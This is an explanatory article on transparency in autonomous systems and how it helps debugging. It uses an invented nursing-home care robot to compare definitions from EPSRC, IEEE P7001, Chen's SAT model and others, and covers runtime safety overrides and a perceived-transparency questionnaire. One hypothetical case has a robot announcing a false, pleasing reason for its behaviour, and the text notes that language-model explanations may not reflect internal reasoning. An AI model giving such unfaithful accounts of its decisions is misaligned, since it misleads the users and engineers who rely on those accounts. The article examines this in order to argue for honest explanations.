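# Transparency in autonomous systems and its use in debugging

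## How an autonomous system chooses what to do, and why watching it is not enough

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions in response to inputs, with varying degrees of human intervention. Examples include household robots, driverless cars, space probes and automated stock-trading programs. Engineers build such systems for places where no operator can go and for jobs too fast for an operator to keep up with. Doing without a crew can also save a good deal of money, as Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) note in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*.

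People watching an autonomous system can see what it does but not why, because the reasons are in its software. Transparency broadly means making the system's internal workings available to someone, though researchers disagree about the exact meaning. One practical use is debugging, which means tracing wrong behaviour to the defect that causes it and correcting that defect.

### From sensing to movement

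Most autonomous machines run a loop. Sensors supply readings, such as a distance or a voltage. Software turns the readings into a model of the world, which may be a single number or a detailed map that includes people. A decision-making component then chooses what to do next, which roboticists call action selection. Finally, a control system converts the chosen action into motor commands and keeps adjusting them to correct for errors such as wheel slip. Dennis and colleagues describe this split as typical, with the decision-making component managing long-term goals and the control system handling the tight, lower-level loops of sensing and reacting.

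Take an invented care robot that carries medicine to the residents of a nursing home. No such product exists, and its program is far simpler than a real one would be. Ten times a second, the program runs down four rules and applies the first that fits:

1. If there is an obstacle within 0.3 m, stop.
2. If the battery reading is under 20%, charge in the dock.
3. If medicine is due, deliver it.
4. Otherwise, wait in the dock.

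This robot's only inputs are a distance, a battery reading, and a yes-or-no signal from the clock indicating whether medicine is due. The charging rule tests the battery reading, which can differ from the battery's actual charge.

The care robot's protection against collisions is the top line of its list. Many systems put that job in a separate mechanism, which can override the main controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016, when a student F-16 pilot passed out in a high-speed turn over Arizona and the aircraft fell into a dive. An automatic ground-collision system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In general, such a mechanism takes in the current state and the main controller's chosen input. If that input is safe, the mechanism passes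 it through unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe input as close to the original as possible. It works the same way whether the main controller is a person or a neural network.

Safety conditions are hard to get right because a system can meet every constraint now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states that break no constraint now from the smaller set in which the controller can continue to meet the constraints. The care robot has a mild version of this problem. At 1 m/s it travels 0.1 m between checks, so an obstacle just outside the 0.3 m limit at one check may be only about 0.2 m away at the next, and the robot has to stop within that distance.

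An action can also be safe without being useful. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier safety filters mostly guard against hazards such as collisions and leaving the road, and do not check whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. Such a filter would allow a care robot to stop safely in a corridor without delivering the pills.

Overrides make it even harder to infer a system's reasoning from its movements, because the main decision-making component may not have selected the movement an observer sees.

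### Three kinds of decision-maker

The care robot runs on a **reactive plan**: a prioritised set of rules, rechecked many times a second, that links conditions to actions. Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994), gave an especially clean version. His programs are ordered lists,

$$K_1 \rightarrow a_1,\quad K_2 \rightarrow a_2,\quad \ldots,\quad K_m \rightarrow a_m$$

where each $K$ is a condition on the sensor readings or on a stored model of the world, and each $a$ is an action. The computer scans from the top and executes the action beside the first condition that holds. The action lasts only as long as its condition remains the first true one. Nilsson's program for driving a robot to a chosen spot has three lines: if the robot is at the spot, do nothing; if it is heading towards the spot, move; otherwise, rotate. Shove this robot off course and the heading condition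 stops holding, so it rotates until the condition holds again and then drives on. Nobody had to write a rule about being shoved.

Nilsson works backwards from a goal. He puts the goal condition at the top, and each action lower down should bring about some condition above it, so a well-formed list eventually reaches its goal if sensing and movement work properly. The care robot's list only ranks duties, and nothing in it guarantees that the medicine ever arrives. Suppose the battery charges to exactly 20%. The robot sets off with the medicine, the reading drops to 19%, and it turns round and goes home. Nilsson assumes some slack in his conditions to reduce this kind of switching back and forth, but the care robot's conditions have none.

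*What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) describes R5, a small tracked robot with six prioritised "drives", including one for avoiding obstacles and one for detecting humans. The priority of its sleep drive starts very low and rises steadily until the robot sleeps. R5 can therefore act differently in identical surroundings, depending on how long ago it last slept.

A **belief-desire-intention agent**, or BDI agent, keeps more explicit records. Its beliefs are stored statements about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The terms come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how humans plan, but in a program a "belief" is an entry in a data structure. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), most of these agents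 choose from existing plans and do not compute new ones while running.

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) give each plan three parts: an event that triggers it, a context condition that the agent's beliefs must satisfy, and a body of steps, some of which may call further plans. In a BDI version of the care robot, the event "medicine due" would start a search for a suitable plan. If the delivery plan required a charged battery and the robot believed its battery was low, the search would fail and the robot would stay put. The goal of delivering the medicine could still remain in memory, where an engineer could find it, whereas the four-rule robot stores no goals.

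A policy is the full mapping from situations to actions, so the care robot's four rules are a policy. With a **learned policy**, nobody writes the mapping. In reinforcement learning, for instance, designers decide what earns reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy over many trials to increase the expected total reward. The policy is often a neural network, a large array of numbers that turns readings into actions. A care robot with a learned policy might match the four rules on every morning tested and still contain no line that mentions 20%. It might go to charge at 20% in a quiet corridor and at 26% in a crowded one. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge some work on provably safe neural controllers, but they judge that these systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees, which is part of their case for a separate safety mechanism.

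### Eight o'clock in the nursing home

Medicine should go out at 8:00. At 8:00 the care robot, the ordinary one with four rules, is sitting in its dock.

The robot may be standing still because its battery is low. In that case the charging rule works as written and overrides the medicine rule, and the fault is that somebody chose the priorities badly. Or the battery may be nearly full, but a faulty sensor reports 12%, so the program sends the robot to charge. Or the battery and its sensor may be fine, but the clock never reported that the medicine was due, so no earlier rule applied and the program used its last one. Each case needs a different repair, but a nurse watching from the doorway would see the same stationary robot in all three.

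With no obstacle nearby, two conditions decide what happens, and they combine in four ways:

| Battery reading | Clock reports medicine due | Rule that applies | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | Yes | Charge in the dock | Robot in dock |
| Under 20% | No | Charge in the dock | Robot in dock |
| 20% or more | Yes | Deliver the medicine | Robot leaves |
| 20% or more | No | Wait in the dock | Robot in dock |

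The robot looks the same from outside in three of the four rows, and either a flat battery or a faulty sensor can produce the behaviour in the top row. The robot's behaviour is therefore compatible with several explanations of why it acted that way.

Watching for longer helps a little. If the robot rolls out at 8:40, the flat battery becomes more plausible, but a clock running forty minutes slow would also make it leave then, as would a sensor that misread for a while and recovered. The robot can also have two defects at once. If the sensor reads low and the clock has failed, an engineer who replaces only the sensor will find the robot still in its dock and may wrongly conclude that the sensor was working.

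All this happens with four rules and two relevant conditions. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions would combine in 1,024 ways, so a robot with only a handful of visible actions would have to use the same action for many different combinations.

### Failures, faults and the checks for them

Engineers have settled terms for this kind of trouble, many of them from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A **failure** is an observable departure from the service the system should deliver. A **fault** is the defect that causes it. An **error** comes between the two and is a part of the system's state that has gone wrong and may lead to a failure. If a programmer typed the wrong time into the care robot's schedule, the typing mistake is the fault, the clock's "no" value at 8:00 is the error, and the undelivered medicine is the failure.

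Not every fault shows in a system's behaviour. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error, and note that many errors never reach the part of the system's state that a user can perceive. The care robot's bad priorities do no harm when the battery is above 20%. If a sensor reports 35% for a battery at 80%, the reading is already wrong, but the robot still delivers its medicine on time. An observer who relies on behaviour alone will therefore miss some faults until somebody misses their medicine.

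**Verification** checks whether a system meets its specification, and **validation** checks whether the specification describes the system people need. Hobbs and colleagues phrase these as "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" If the four rules are the specification, a care robot that charges a flat battery at 8:00 passes verification. The fault is in the rules, so only validation would catch it. The misreading sensor is a more ordinary defect, because the program acts on a false number.

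In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, when a system fails verification, engineers diagnose and correct the fault, and these two steps make up **debugging**. They then verify the system again, in case the repair has broken something else. A repair to the care robot could easily do so. Moving the medicine rule above the charging rule makes the robot leave its dock at 8:00 as intended, but also makes it leave when its battery is at 3%.

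### What onlookers fill in

People interpret a system's actions through a **mental model**, a working idea of how the system behaves and why. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses $\mathcal{M}^R_h$ for a person's model of the robot and $\mathcal{M}^R$ for the model with which the robot actually plans. When the two differ, good behaviour can look faulty. Wang and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that a user has asked to load cups into the dishwasher. The robot is next to the cups, but it drives to the dishwasher first and opens the door, because it cannot do that with its hands full. A user who has not thought of this thinks the robot is ignoring the cups.

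Wortham and Theodorou (2017), in *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, recount a similar case from a 2006 study in an American community hospital. The nursing staff kept looking for reasons for the robots' actions, and asked questions like "Is the robot supposed to do this or did I do something wrong?" They sometimes mistook correct behaviour for an error. Wortham and Theodorou add that debugging from behaviour alone gets harder as robots' reasoning grows more complex, even for the people who design them. They offer no measurements, but the arithmetic of the care robot makes the claim easy to believe.

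Wortham and colleagues tested ordinary observers by showing 22 people a five-minute video of the robot R5 and asking what it was doing and why. Their answers averaged 1.86 out of 6 for accuracy. This was a small pilot study of one odd-looking machine, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but many people credited the robot with far more complex aims than it had. One viewer, who had a science or engineering background and had seen a live display of the robot's drives next to the video, wondered whether it was mapping the area before throwing something into a bucket.

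People often explain a machine's behaviour by giving it a human motive. Wortham (2016), writing for the World Economic Forum, gives the examples of a car that does "not want" to start and a toaster that "likes" burning toast. Psychologists call this habit anthropomorphism. *On seeing human* (2007) attributes it to the ease with which knowledge about humans comes to mind, the wish to explain and understand other agents, and the desire for company. The wish to understand is the most relevant to a puzzling robot. In five studies reported in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues strengthened this wish, in some cases by making a nonhuman agent seem less predictable, and people anthropomorphised more. If this carries over to robots, people will be most inclined to attribute motives to a machine when its behaviour is hardest to understand.

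Explaining a robot's behaviour by a motive can still be good enough for some purposes. Wortham and colleagues argue that a model of another mind doesn't have to be accurate as long as it predicts behaviour. A nurse who thinks the care robot "gets tired in the mornings" may sensibly carry the 8:00 medicine herself. But an engineer has to decide whether to install a new sensor, correct the clock or reorder the rules, and the nurse's explanation doesn't help with that decision.

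## Competing definitions of transparency

The nurse watching the care robot at 8:00 needs information that its movements do not give her. Most people who write rules for such machines would say the robot lacks transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) cites a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, in which transparency appeared in 73, more often than any other principle. The paper adds that each set has its own vague definition of transparency, and that researchers disagree just as much.

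The choice of definition affects debugging, because a manufacturer can fully satisfy some definitions and still leave an engineer unable to tell a flat battery from a faulty sensor. The definitions differ mainly in what information the system must provide and whether anyone has to understand it.

### Honesty about being a machine

In 2011 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British research funder, issued its Principles of Robotics. Principle four is that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and that "their machine nature should be transparent". The worry is that people will mistake a machine for something more. Winfield and colleagues give the example of RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot. One risk they list is that a child will come to believe the bear cares about them.

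This principle concerns what kind of thing the robot is and has little to do with how it makes decisions. A care robot with a plain metal casing and no face would satisfy it even if no one could tell why the robot was sitting in its dock at 8:00.

Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, also find the wording too easy to satisfy. A manufacturer could put technical documentation online and call the robot transparent, even though users would have to find, read and understand it, which some couldn't do. They take the ban on deception as a reason for a stronger definition, in which transparency is a general property of the robot's decision-making.

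### Warnings about errors and surprises

Another group of definitions began with the danger of relying on a machine that makes mistakes. According to Theodorou and colleagues, one of the earliest came from Dzindolet and colleagues in 2003, who took transparency to mean telling users about a system's tendency to make errors in a given context. Participants in that study knew their system was not completely reliable, and extra feedback about its failures helped them learn when they could depend on it. In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands similarly recommended that people overseeing military robots that detect and attack targets receive alerts about anything in the situation that affects the system's reliability.

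A reliability report for the care robot might show that it delivers 97% of doses within ten minutes. That would help a nurse decide whether to keep a trolley ready, but it wouldn't help an engineer find out why today's dose is late. A report that the battery sensor tends to read low in cold rooms would be more useful to the engineer, because it gives her a possible cause to check.

Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, studied how people assign credit and blame when they work with a robot. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, quote their definition as "Transparency is the robot offering explanations of its actions". The 2006 experiment used a narrower version in which, according to Theodorou and colleagues, the robot alerted its user only when it detected that its own behaviour was unexpected. Kim and Hinds found that transparency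 mattered more as the robot became more autonomous and the user had less control.

Theodorou and colleagues object that this may replace one black box with another, because nobody can guarantee that a robot will recognise its own misbehaviour. If the care robot's faulty sensor reports 12%, for example, the rules require the robot to charge, so nothing triggers an alert. An engineer could add a check for implausible readings, since no battery falls from 90% to 12% in a tenth of a second. The check would flag the drop without identifying its cause. Theodorou and colleagues accept that such a check is worth having, because misbehaviour is often easier to recognise than to diagnose, and an engineer would at least know which moment to investigate.

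They complain more broadly that reports of errors and surprises cover only exceptional circumstances. If the care robot stays in its dock because somebody ranked charging above medicine, nothing exceptional has happened inside the program, because its sensor is accurate and it applied the right rule.

### What an operator needs to see

Military researchers focused on a different user, an operator who supervises a machine and must decide whether to let it continue. Lyons and Havig, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, argue that people and machines need shared awareness and shared intent to work well as a team, and they propose ways to represent information so that both develop. They build on a model of human-robot transparency that Lyons published in 2013. Theodorou and colleagues cite this model as an example of research that looks only at collaboration. They want transparency in other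 settings too, including competitions between humans and robots.

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, worked out the operator's needs in more detail for the US Army Research Laboratory. They define agent transparency as "the descriptive quality of an interface" that allows an operator to comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. Their model, known as SAT, adapts Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness. In Endsley's theory, a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues sort the information an agent should supply into three corresponding levels. Applied to the care robot at 8:00, with an accurate battery reading of 12%, they might look like this:

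| SAT level | What the operator receives | Care robot at 8:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "Charging in the dock. Medicine is due." |
| 2 | The reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them | "Battery reads 12%. Under 20%, charging comes before delivery." |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, with the chance of success and any uncertainty | "Should leave at about 8:40. May turn back if the reading drops under 20% on the way." |

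In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate aspects of transparency, and an operator may not always need all of them at once. Someone with seconds to decide may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its likely outcome. An engineer looking for a fault would most need level 2, the reasoning, because it shows which rule the system applied and which reading triggered it.

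Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to always increase trust. An operator who learns from an interface that an agent is unreliable should trust the agent less.

The table also lists information that the care robot does not have. Its program stores no goals and makes no predictions, so its internal state contains nothing to display at level 3. A programmer would have to write a new component that estimates charging time. For example, if the battery gains one percentage point every five minutes, the component would estimate 40 minutes to charge from 12% to 20%. This component could have faults, and the robot's decisions would not depend on it. An interface can therefore have all three levels and still contain statements that played no part in the robot's choice.

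### Information on request

Theodorou and colleagues want the means of inspection built into the robot. They define a robot as transparent to inspection if its end user can request accurate interpretations of its capabilities, goals, progress towards those goals, sensory inputs and reliability, as well as reports of unexpected events. The information must also be understandable to humans. This definition covers the earlier concerns about reliability and surprises and adds the robot's ordinary operation.

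They had debugging in mind from the start. They write that a developer who can inspect a robot's decision mechanism could see which actions it selects, why it selects them and how it moves from one to the next, much as programmers step through conventional software. But their list of what a user should be able to request omits the reasons for an action. A manufacturer following the list literally could report the care robot's battery reading and its progress without disclosing that charging takes priority over medicine.

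Making the information understandable also means leaving some of it out. Theodorou and colleagues point out that a robot can make decisions faster than people can tell them apart. The care robot goes through its rules 36,000 times an hour, too fast for any nurse to follow as it happens.

Theodorou and Wortham later worked with Winfield and colleagues to describe P7001, a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE. The draft defines transparency as passing information from the system "or its designers" to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior", and presented "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder".

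Because the definition includes the words "or its designers", records of development decisions count as well as anything the machine displays. The stakeholder can request an explanation of the system's status at one moment or over a period, or of the general principles behind its decisions. The definition therefore covers an investigation of last week's missed dose as well as a live display.

Winfield and colleagues explain "honest" as ruling out false or deceptive information. Suppose the care robot's screen shows "Battery at 12%" when the battery is nearly full and the sensor is faulty. The message gives the number that made the program choose charging, but it is false as a statement about the battery. "Battery sensor reads 12%" is true, gives the same cause, and gives an engineer a reason to test the sensor before replacing the battery.

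The draft names five groups of stakeholders: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. It doesn't list developers, whom Winfield and colleagues class among those who apply the standard, not those who benefit from it. An engineer who repairs a care robot would gain most from what the draft requires for accident investigators, since both start with a failure and look for its cause.

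IEEE (2022) published the finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, on 4 March 2022. According to IEEE, its underlying principle is that people should always be able to understand how and why a system behaved as it did. This principle is demanding because "always" allows no exceptions. An engineer could satisfy it for the care robot with four written rules by keeping a good record of the inputs. If the robot had a learned policy instead, she might have the same record and still be unable to say why the policy responded as it did.

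Public bodies have their own definitions of transparency. Winfield and colleagues report that the European Commission's expert group on trustworthy AI treats it as a combination of traceability, explainability and communication. The OECD describes it as a means of understanding and challenging the outcomes of decisions. Someone denied a loan by an automated system needs grounds for an appeal, which may be quite different from the information an engineer needs to repair the system.

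The EU's AI Act also makes transparency a legal requirement. Angelopoulos and colleagues quote a version of Article 13 that requires enough transparency for providers and users "to reasonably understand the system's functioning". This version is similar to P7001's requirement that information be meaningful to its recipient, but contains nothing about honesty. The adopted text, which may differ, determines manufacturers' duties.

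### Terms that overlap with transparency

**Explainability** causes the most confusion. The P7001 draft defines it as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders", which makes it one part of transparency. A log might make a care robot transparent to an engineer without making it explainable to a resident.

*Should robots display what they hear?* (2025) describes another body of work, in which transparency concerns what a robot is doing and explainability concerns why. In that usage, a screen that displays "Charging" provides transparency, and adding "because the battery sensor reads 12%" provides explainability. Under the P7001 draft, "Charging" alone would hardly count as transparent, because it doesn't tell the user why the robot is charging.

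In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) use explainability for a robot's ability to communicate the reasons behind its decisions, and **interpretability** for revealing the inner workings of the AI models that govern it. The ordinary care robot is easy to interpret because anyone can read its four rules. To interpret a learned policy, a researcher would have to work out what the numbers inside the network do.

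**Legibility** and **predictability** describe how a robot behaves in front of an observer. Mazzola and colleagues call a movement legible when it is distinctive enough to show the robot's goal, and predictable when it matches what people expect from a goal they already know. When a robot is going to the left of two neighbouring rooms at the far end of a corridor, a nurse who knows its destination will expect it to take the direct route. A nurse who doesn't know may be unable to tell which room it is going to until it is almost there. If the robot swung left early, the second nurse would learn its destination sooner, but the first might wonder why it had taken a detour.

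Some definitions equate transparency with predictability. Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, quote Miller's statement that "Transparency is essentially the opposite of unpredictability". They also quote a definition based on the ability to anticipate a system's next actions from previous experience and the current interaction. A nurse could learn to predict a care robot's actions by watching it for a month, without knowing any of its rules.

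Transparency can even describe a device whose user does not need to see how it works. Mazzola and colleagues discuss "transparency-in-use", where a device is so easy to understand in operation that people can keep their attention on the task, and contrast it with disclosure of how an AI system functions. A care robot could be very easy to use and still give an engineer no information when it stops working.

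### Measuring perceived transparency

Angelopoulos and colleagues asked people how transparent a robot seemed to them. They wrote 64 statements, 16 each on explainability, legibility, predictability and "meta-understanding", their term for a person's overall picture of how the robot works. People rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

In the first experiment, 322 people each saw one of eight sets of pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. The researchers made the robot's explainability, legibility and predictability either high or low, which gives the eight combinations. They then used exploratory factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements that people tend to answer in similar ways. After removing weak, ambiguous and repetitive statements, they had 26 left in three groups:

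| Factor | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illegibility | 10 | "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me." |
| Explainability | 7 | "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions." |
| Predictability | 9 | "The robot's behavior is predictable." |

Meta-understanding did not emerge as a separate factor. Most of its remaining items were grouped with legibility in the first group, which suggests that people who can't tell what a robot is doing also feel that they don't understand how it works.

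The second experiment tested the questionnaire, now called TOROS, on 901 people in English, German and Italian. They watched videos of the humanoid robot Pepper behaving with either high or low transparency. The researchers took 0.90 as the minimum acceptable value on a common index of how well the three-factor structure fitted the answers. The English and Italian versions met it, with values of 0.930 and 0.943, while the German version fell slightly short at 0.890.

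The scale's reliability figures are high. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a group of statements, was between 0.926 and 0.930 for the three factors in the first experiment and between 0.920 and 0.951 in the second. In its standardised form, for $k$ statements with an average correlation of $\bar r$ between pairs, alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

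Seven statements with an average correlation of 0.6 would have an alpha of about 0.91. Adding more statements that correlate equally well would raise it further. A high alpha shows that the statements belong together, but they could still measure something other than transparency.

One reviewer suspected that this had happened with Illegibility. Eight of its ten statements are negatively worded, and people often answer negative statements differently whatever the subject. Angelopoulos and colleagues responded by testing a model that separated the positive statements from the negative ones. It fitted poorly in all three languages, which is reasonable evidence against the suspicion. A model with a single overall transparency factor also fitted poorly. They advise researchers to treat the three scores separately and to interpret any combined score with caution.

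Comparisons between languages need similar care because the statistical tests did not show that people with the same view of a robot would give the same ratings in English, German and Italian. A German average of 5 may therefore not be equivalent to an English average of 5.

In the first experiment, making the robot more explainable raised its predictability ratings more than making it more predictable did (partial eta squared of 0.12 versus 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1). This may be partly because the pictures varied explainability more strongly than predictability. Still, people who received an explanation evidently felt better able to predict the robot, though nobody tested whether they could.

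TOROS is of limited use for debugging. The participants all viewed pictures or videos online, so they had no way of knowing whether an explanation was true, and none of the 26 statements covers this. In the pilot study of the robot R5, by contrast, Wortham and colleagues marked viewers' answers for accuracy, so a robot could score well on TOROS and badly on their measure, or the reverse.

### Four cases that divide the definitions

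The differences are easier to see in awkward cases. Take four versions of the care robot:

- **The unread manual.** The manufacturer prints the four rules in a manual, and the manual stays in a drawer.
- **The public network.** The robot has a learned policy, and the manufacturer publishes every weight, meaning every number in the network.
- **The pleasing reason.** The robot stays in its dock because its battery reading is low, but its speaker announces that it is letting the residents sleep.
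- **The familiar habit.** A robot with a learned policy always goes to charge at 26% in a crowded corridor. Every nurse knows this, and nobody knows why.

The researchers did not rule on all of these cases themselves, so the verdicts below come from applying their wording.

| Definition | Unread manual | Public network | Pleasing reason | Familiar habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC principle four: machine nature is plain | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
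| Dzindolet and colleagues: users learn about errors | No | No | No | Only if they know how often it errs |
| Kim and Hinds: the robot explains its actions | No | No | Yes, read literally | No |
| Chen and colleagues: the operator comprehends the agent | No | No | No | Partly |
| Theodorou and colleagues: accurate information on request | No | No | No | No |
| P7001 draft: honest, relevant and meaningful information | At the lowest level | Not for most people | No | No |
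| Miller: the opposite of unpredictability | No | No | Only if it helps people predict | Yes |

The manual shows a gap between the P7001 draft's definition of transparency and its test. If nobody opens the drawer, the manual seems to give the nurses no information. Yet the draft's lowest level for users requires only that a manual exists, and an assessor checks whether the required feature is present. An unread manual can still be valuable when something goes wrong, because an engineer who opened it would see at once that charging comes before medicine.

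Winfield and colleagues themselves ask whether a system like the network is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but cannot understand the behaviour that emerges from them. A file of several million numbers is not in a meaningful form for a resident. An engineer could run the network on her own computer and lower the battery reading one point at a time until the network's choice changed. She would find the 26% threshold and could reproduce it, but would still not know why it was there.

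The pleasing reason shows why a definition needs a condition about truth. Kim and Hinds's sentence has none, though they presumably did not mean to allow made-up explanations. Truth alone is not enough. If the residents really do like to sleep late, the robot could instead announce "The residents like to sleep late", which would be true but had no influence on its choice. A faithful explanation names what caused the decision. The P7001 draft excludes this second announcement because it requires both honesty and information relevant to causes. Mazzola and colleagues warn that explanations from language models can also be convincing without reflecting a system's internal reasoning.

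The robot that gives a pleasing reason would probably score well on TOROS, since the scale's explainability statements reward short, clear announcements. That result is fair for a scale of perceived transparency, but it is not evidence that anyone understood the robot.

In the case of the familiar habit, the definitions differ on whether transparency requires reasons. The nurses know what the robot will do next, which is part of what Chen and colleagues want an operator to know, and that may be all they need to plan a morning's work. If the habit changes and the robot starts charging at 35%, the nurses will be the first to notice, but they won't know whether the cause is the sensor, the crowd or an update to the policy.

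The P7001 draft has the most useful definition for debugging because it is the only one of the seven that explicitly requires information to be both honest and relevant to the causes of the system's behavior. However, it does not list developers among the beneficiaries.

### A log or an interpretation

P7001's drafters did not settle what form the information should take. Winfield and colleagues ask whether a system need only provide raw information, such as a log, or must also put it in context, for instance as an explanation. Some participants doubted that context was desirable, because a system interpreting its own behaviour could introduce biases or errors.

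Between 8:00 and 8:40 the care robot checks its rules 24,000 times. A full log would have a line for each check, with the time, distance, battery reading, clock signal and the rule that applied. Nearly every line would look the same. A nurse would learn nothing from the log, and even an engineer would want software to find the few lines where something changed. The obvious interpretation is one sentence: "The robot stayed in its dock because its battery was low."

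If the sensor is faulty, a summary that says the battery was low is wrong. The log is safer because it records only the sensor's reading of 12%, not the battery's actual charge. An engineer who scrolled back through the log might also find a sudden drop from 90%, which points to a faulty sensor. A summary that began at 8:00 would have left out that drop.

But a log can also contain too little. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes driverless cars with simple event recorders, from which investigators could learn what went wrong but not why. The care robot's log avoids this problem only because its designers chose to record the rule that applied at each check. A learned policy has no rule to record, so even if its log held every input and action, someone would still have to supply the reasons afterwards.

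A manufacturer could provide both the log and the explanation, and link each sentence of the explanation to the log entries it is based on. An engineer could then check the explanation before acting on it. The nurse at 8:00 would still have only the explanation and no practical way to check it.

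## What transparency is meant to achieve

People ask for transparency for at least seven purposes, and the nurse's purpose determines whether it matters that she cannot check the explanation.

Weller's *Challenges for Transparency* (2017) points out that objective measures of transparency are hard to find, so the tests in the last column below are plausible but not established.

| Purpose | Who benefits | What they must be able to do | What would count as success |
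|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developers, and users of the repaired system | Trace a failure to its fault | They find known faults more often, or sooner |
| Verification and certification | Certifiers and the people they protect | Compare the system with its specification | They pass sound systems and reject unsound ones |
| Accident investigation | Future users | Establish what happened, why, and what to change | Similar accidents become rarer |
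| Accountability | People the system harms | Find out who must answer for a decision | Responsibility falls on those who had control |
| Trust calibration | Users | Rely on the system when it is reliable and step in when it is not | Reliance matches actual reliability |
| Contesting a decision | The person it affects | Identify a wrong fact or a bad rule | Wrong decisions change and right ones stand |
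| Public understanding | Society | Judge the system's strengths and limits | Public beliefs about the system are accurate |

### What each purpose demands

A system may need debugging even when its behaviour looks right. Weller describes an image classifier that reliably tells wolves from huskies on its test images. An explanation of its individual decisions might show that it relies on snow in the background, in which case it will probably do badly on other pictures. A developer who saw only the test score would have no reason to look for a fault.

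Certifiers may need less transparency. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield writes that they need technical details of how a system works, along with verified test results. Weller thinks society may accept safety tests like those for aircraft autopilots. If a driverless car passes them and accidents are extremely rare, it may make sense to go ahead without full transparency, and engineers might do more good by working directly on safety. That depends on how well the tests cover the situations the car will meet, because a system can pass a test for the wrong reason, as the husky classifier did.

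Weller and Winfield both want transparency to build users' trust, but trust calibration sometimes requires users to trust a system less. In *Robots and Transparency* (2019), Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues review studies with mixed results. In some, transparency made little difference to how people assigned credit and blame or judged a robot's competence, and in one it made people think worse of the robot. That last result would be a success for calibration if people had thought too highly of the robot before, though a manufacturer would probably call it a failure.

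To contest a decision, a person needs something specific to dispute. Felzmann and colleagues cite a recital of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which says that someone subject to a significant automated decision should be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and get an explanation. A loan applicant who is told "We recorded your income as £12,000" can point out a missing zero, which she could not do if told only "Your application scored 412".

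Public understanding is the vaguest of the seven purposes. Weller describes it as society becoming comfortable with a system's strengths and limitations, and overcoming "a reasonable fear of the unknown". Comfort is a poor test because people can be comfortable with a dangerous machine. *Seeing without knowing* criticises the related assumption that anyone who can see a system also knows how it works and can govern it.

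### Audiences and beneficiaries

Weller sorts types of transparency by the people involved. A developer wants to see what a system does well or badly, and why, to improve it. A user wants to predict what it will do in unforeseen circumstances, and sometimes to check a particular decision. A regulator wants to audit a trail of decisions in detail after an event such as a car crash, which may require storing key data and tracing each logical step. A deployer, who owns the system and releases it to users, wants people to keep using it, and perhaps to buy something.

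When a deployer explains a decision to its customers in order to keep them comfortable, the explanation benefits the deployer rather than the customers, which Weller finds worrying. He thinks the other kinds of transparency broadly benefit society if the explanations are faithful, meaning that they convey a true understanding and hide no important details.

He illustrates the danger with a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a busy library photocopier. Asking without giving a reason worked 60% of the time, and adding that they were in a rush worked 94% of the time. Saying "because I have to make copies" worked 93% of the time, although that reason applies to anyone using a photocopier. Letting someone go first is a small favor, so nurses may be harder to satisfy when medicine is late. Still, a deployer that measured only whether the nurses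 stopped complaining could not tell an empty explanation from a useful one.

A deployer can also persuade people by choosing which truths to tell. Suppose the care robot's battery really is at 12%. "The battery was low" and "Our engineers ranked charging above medicine" are both true explanations of the late dose, but the robot's supplier has an obvious reason to prefer the first. The commercial interest can be explicit. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* suggests that explanations for consumers remain rare partly because organisations have not found a way to make money from them, and considers advertising as a solution.

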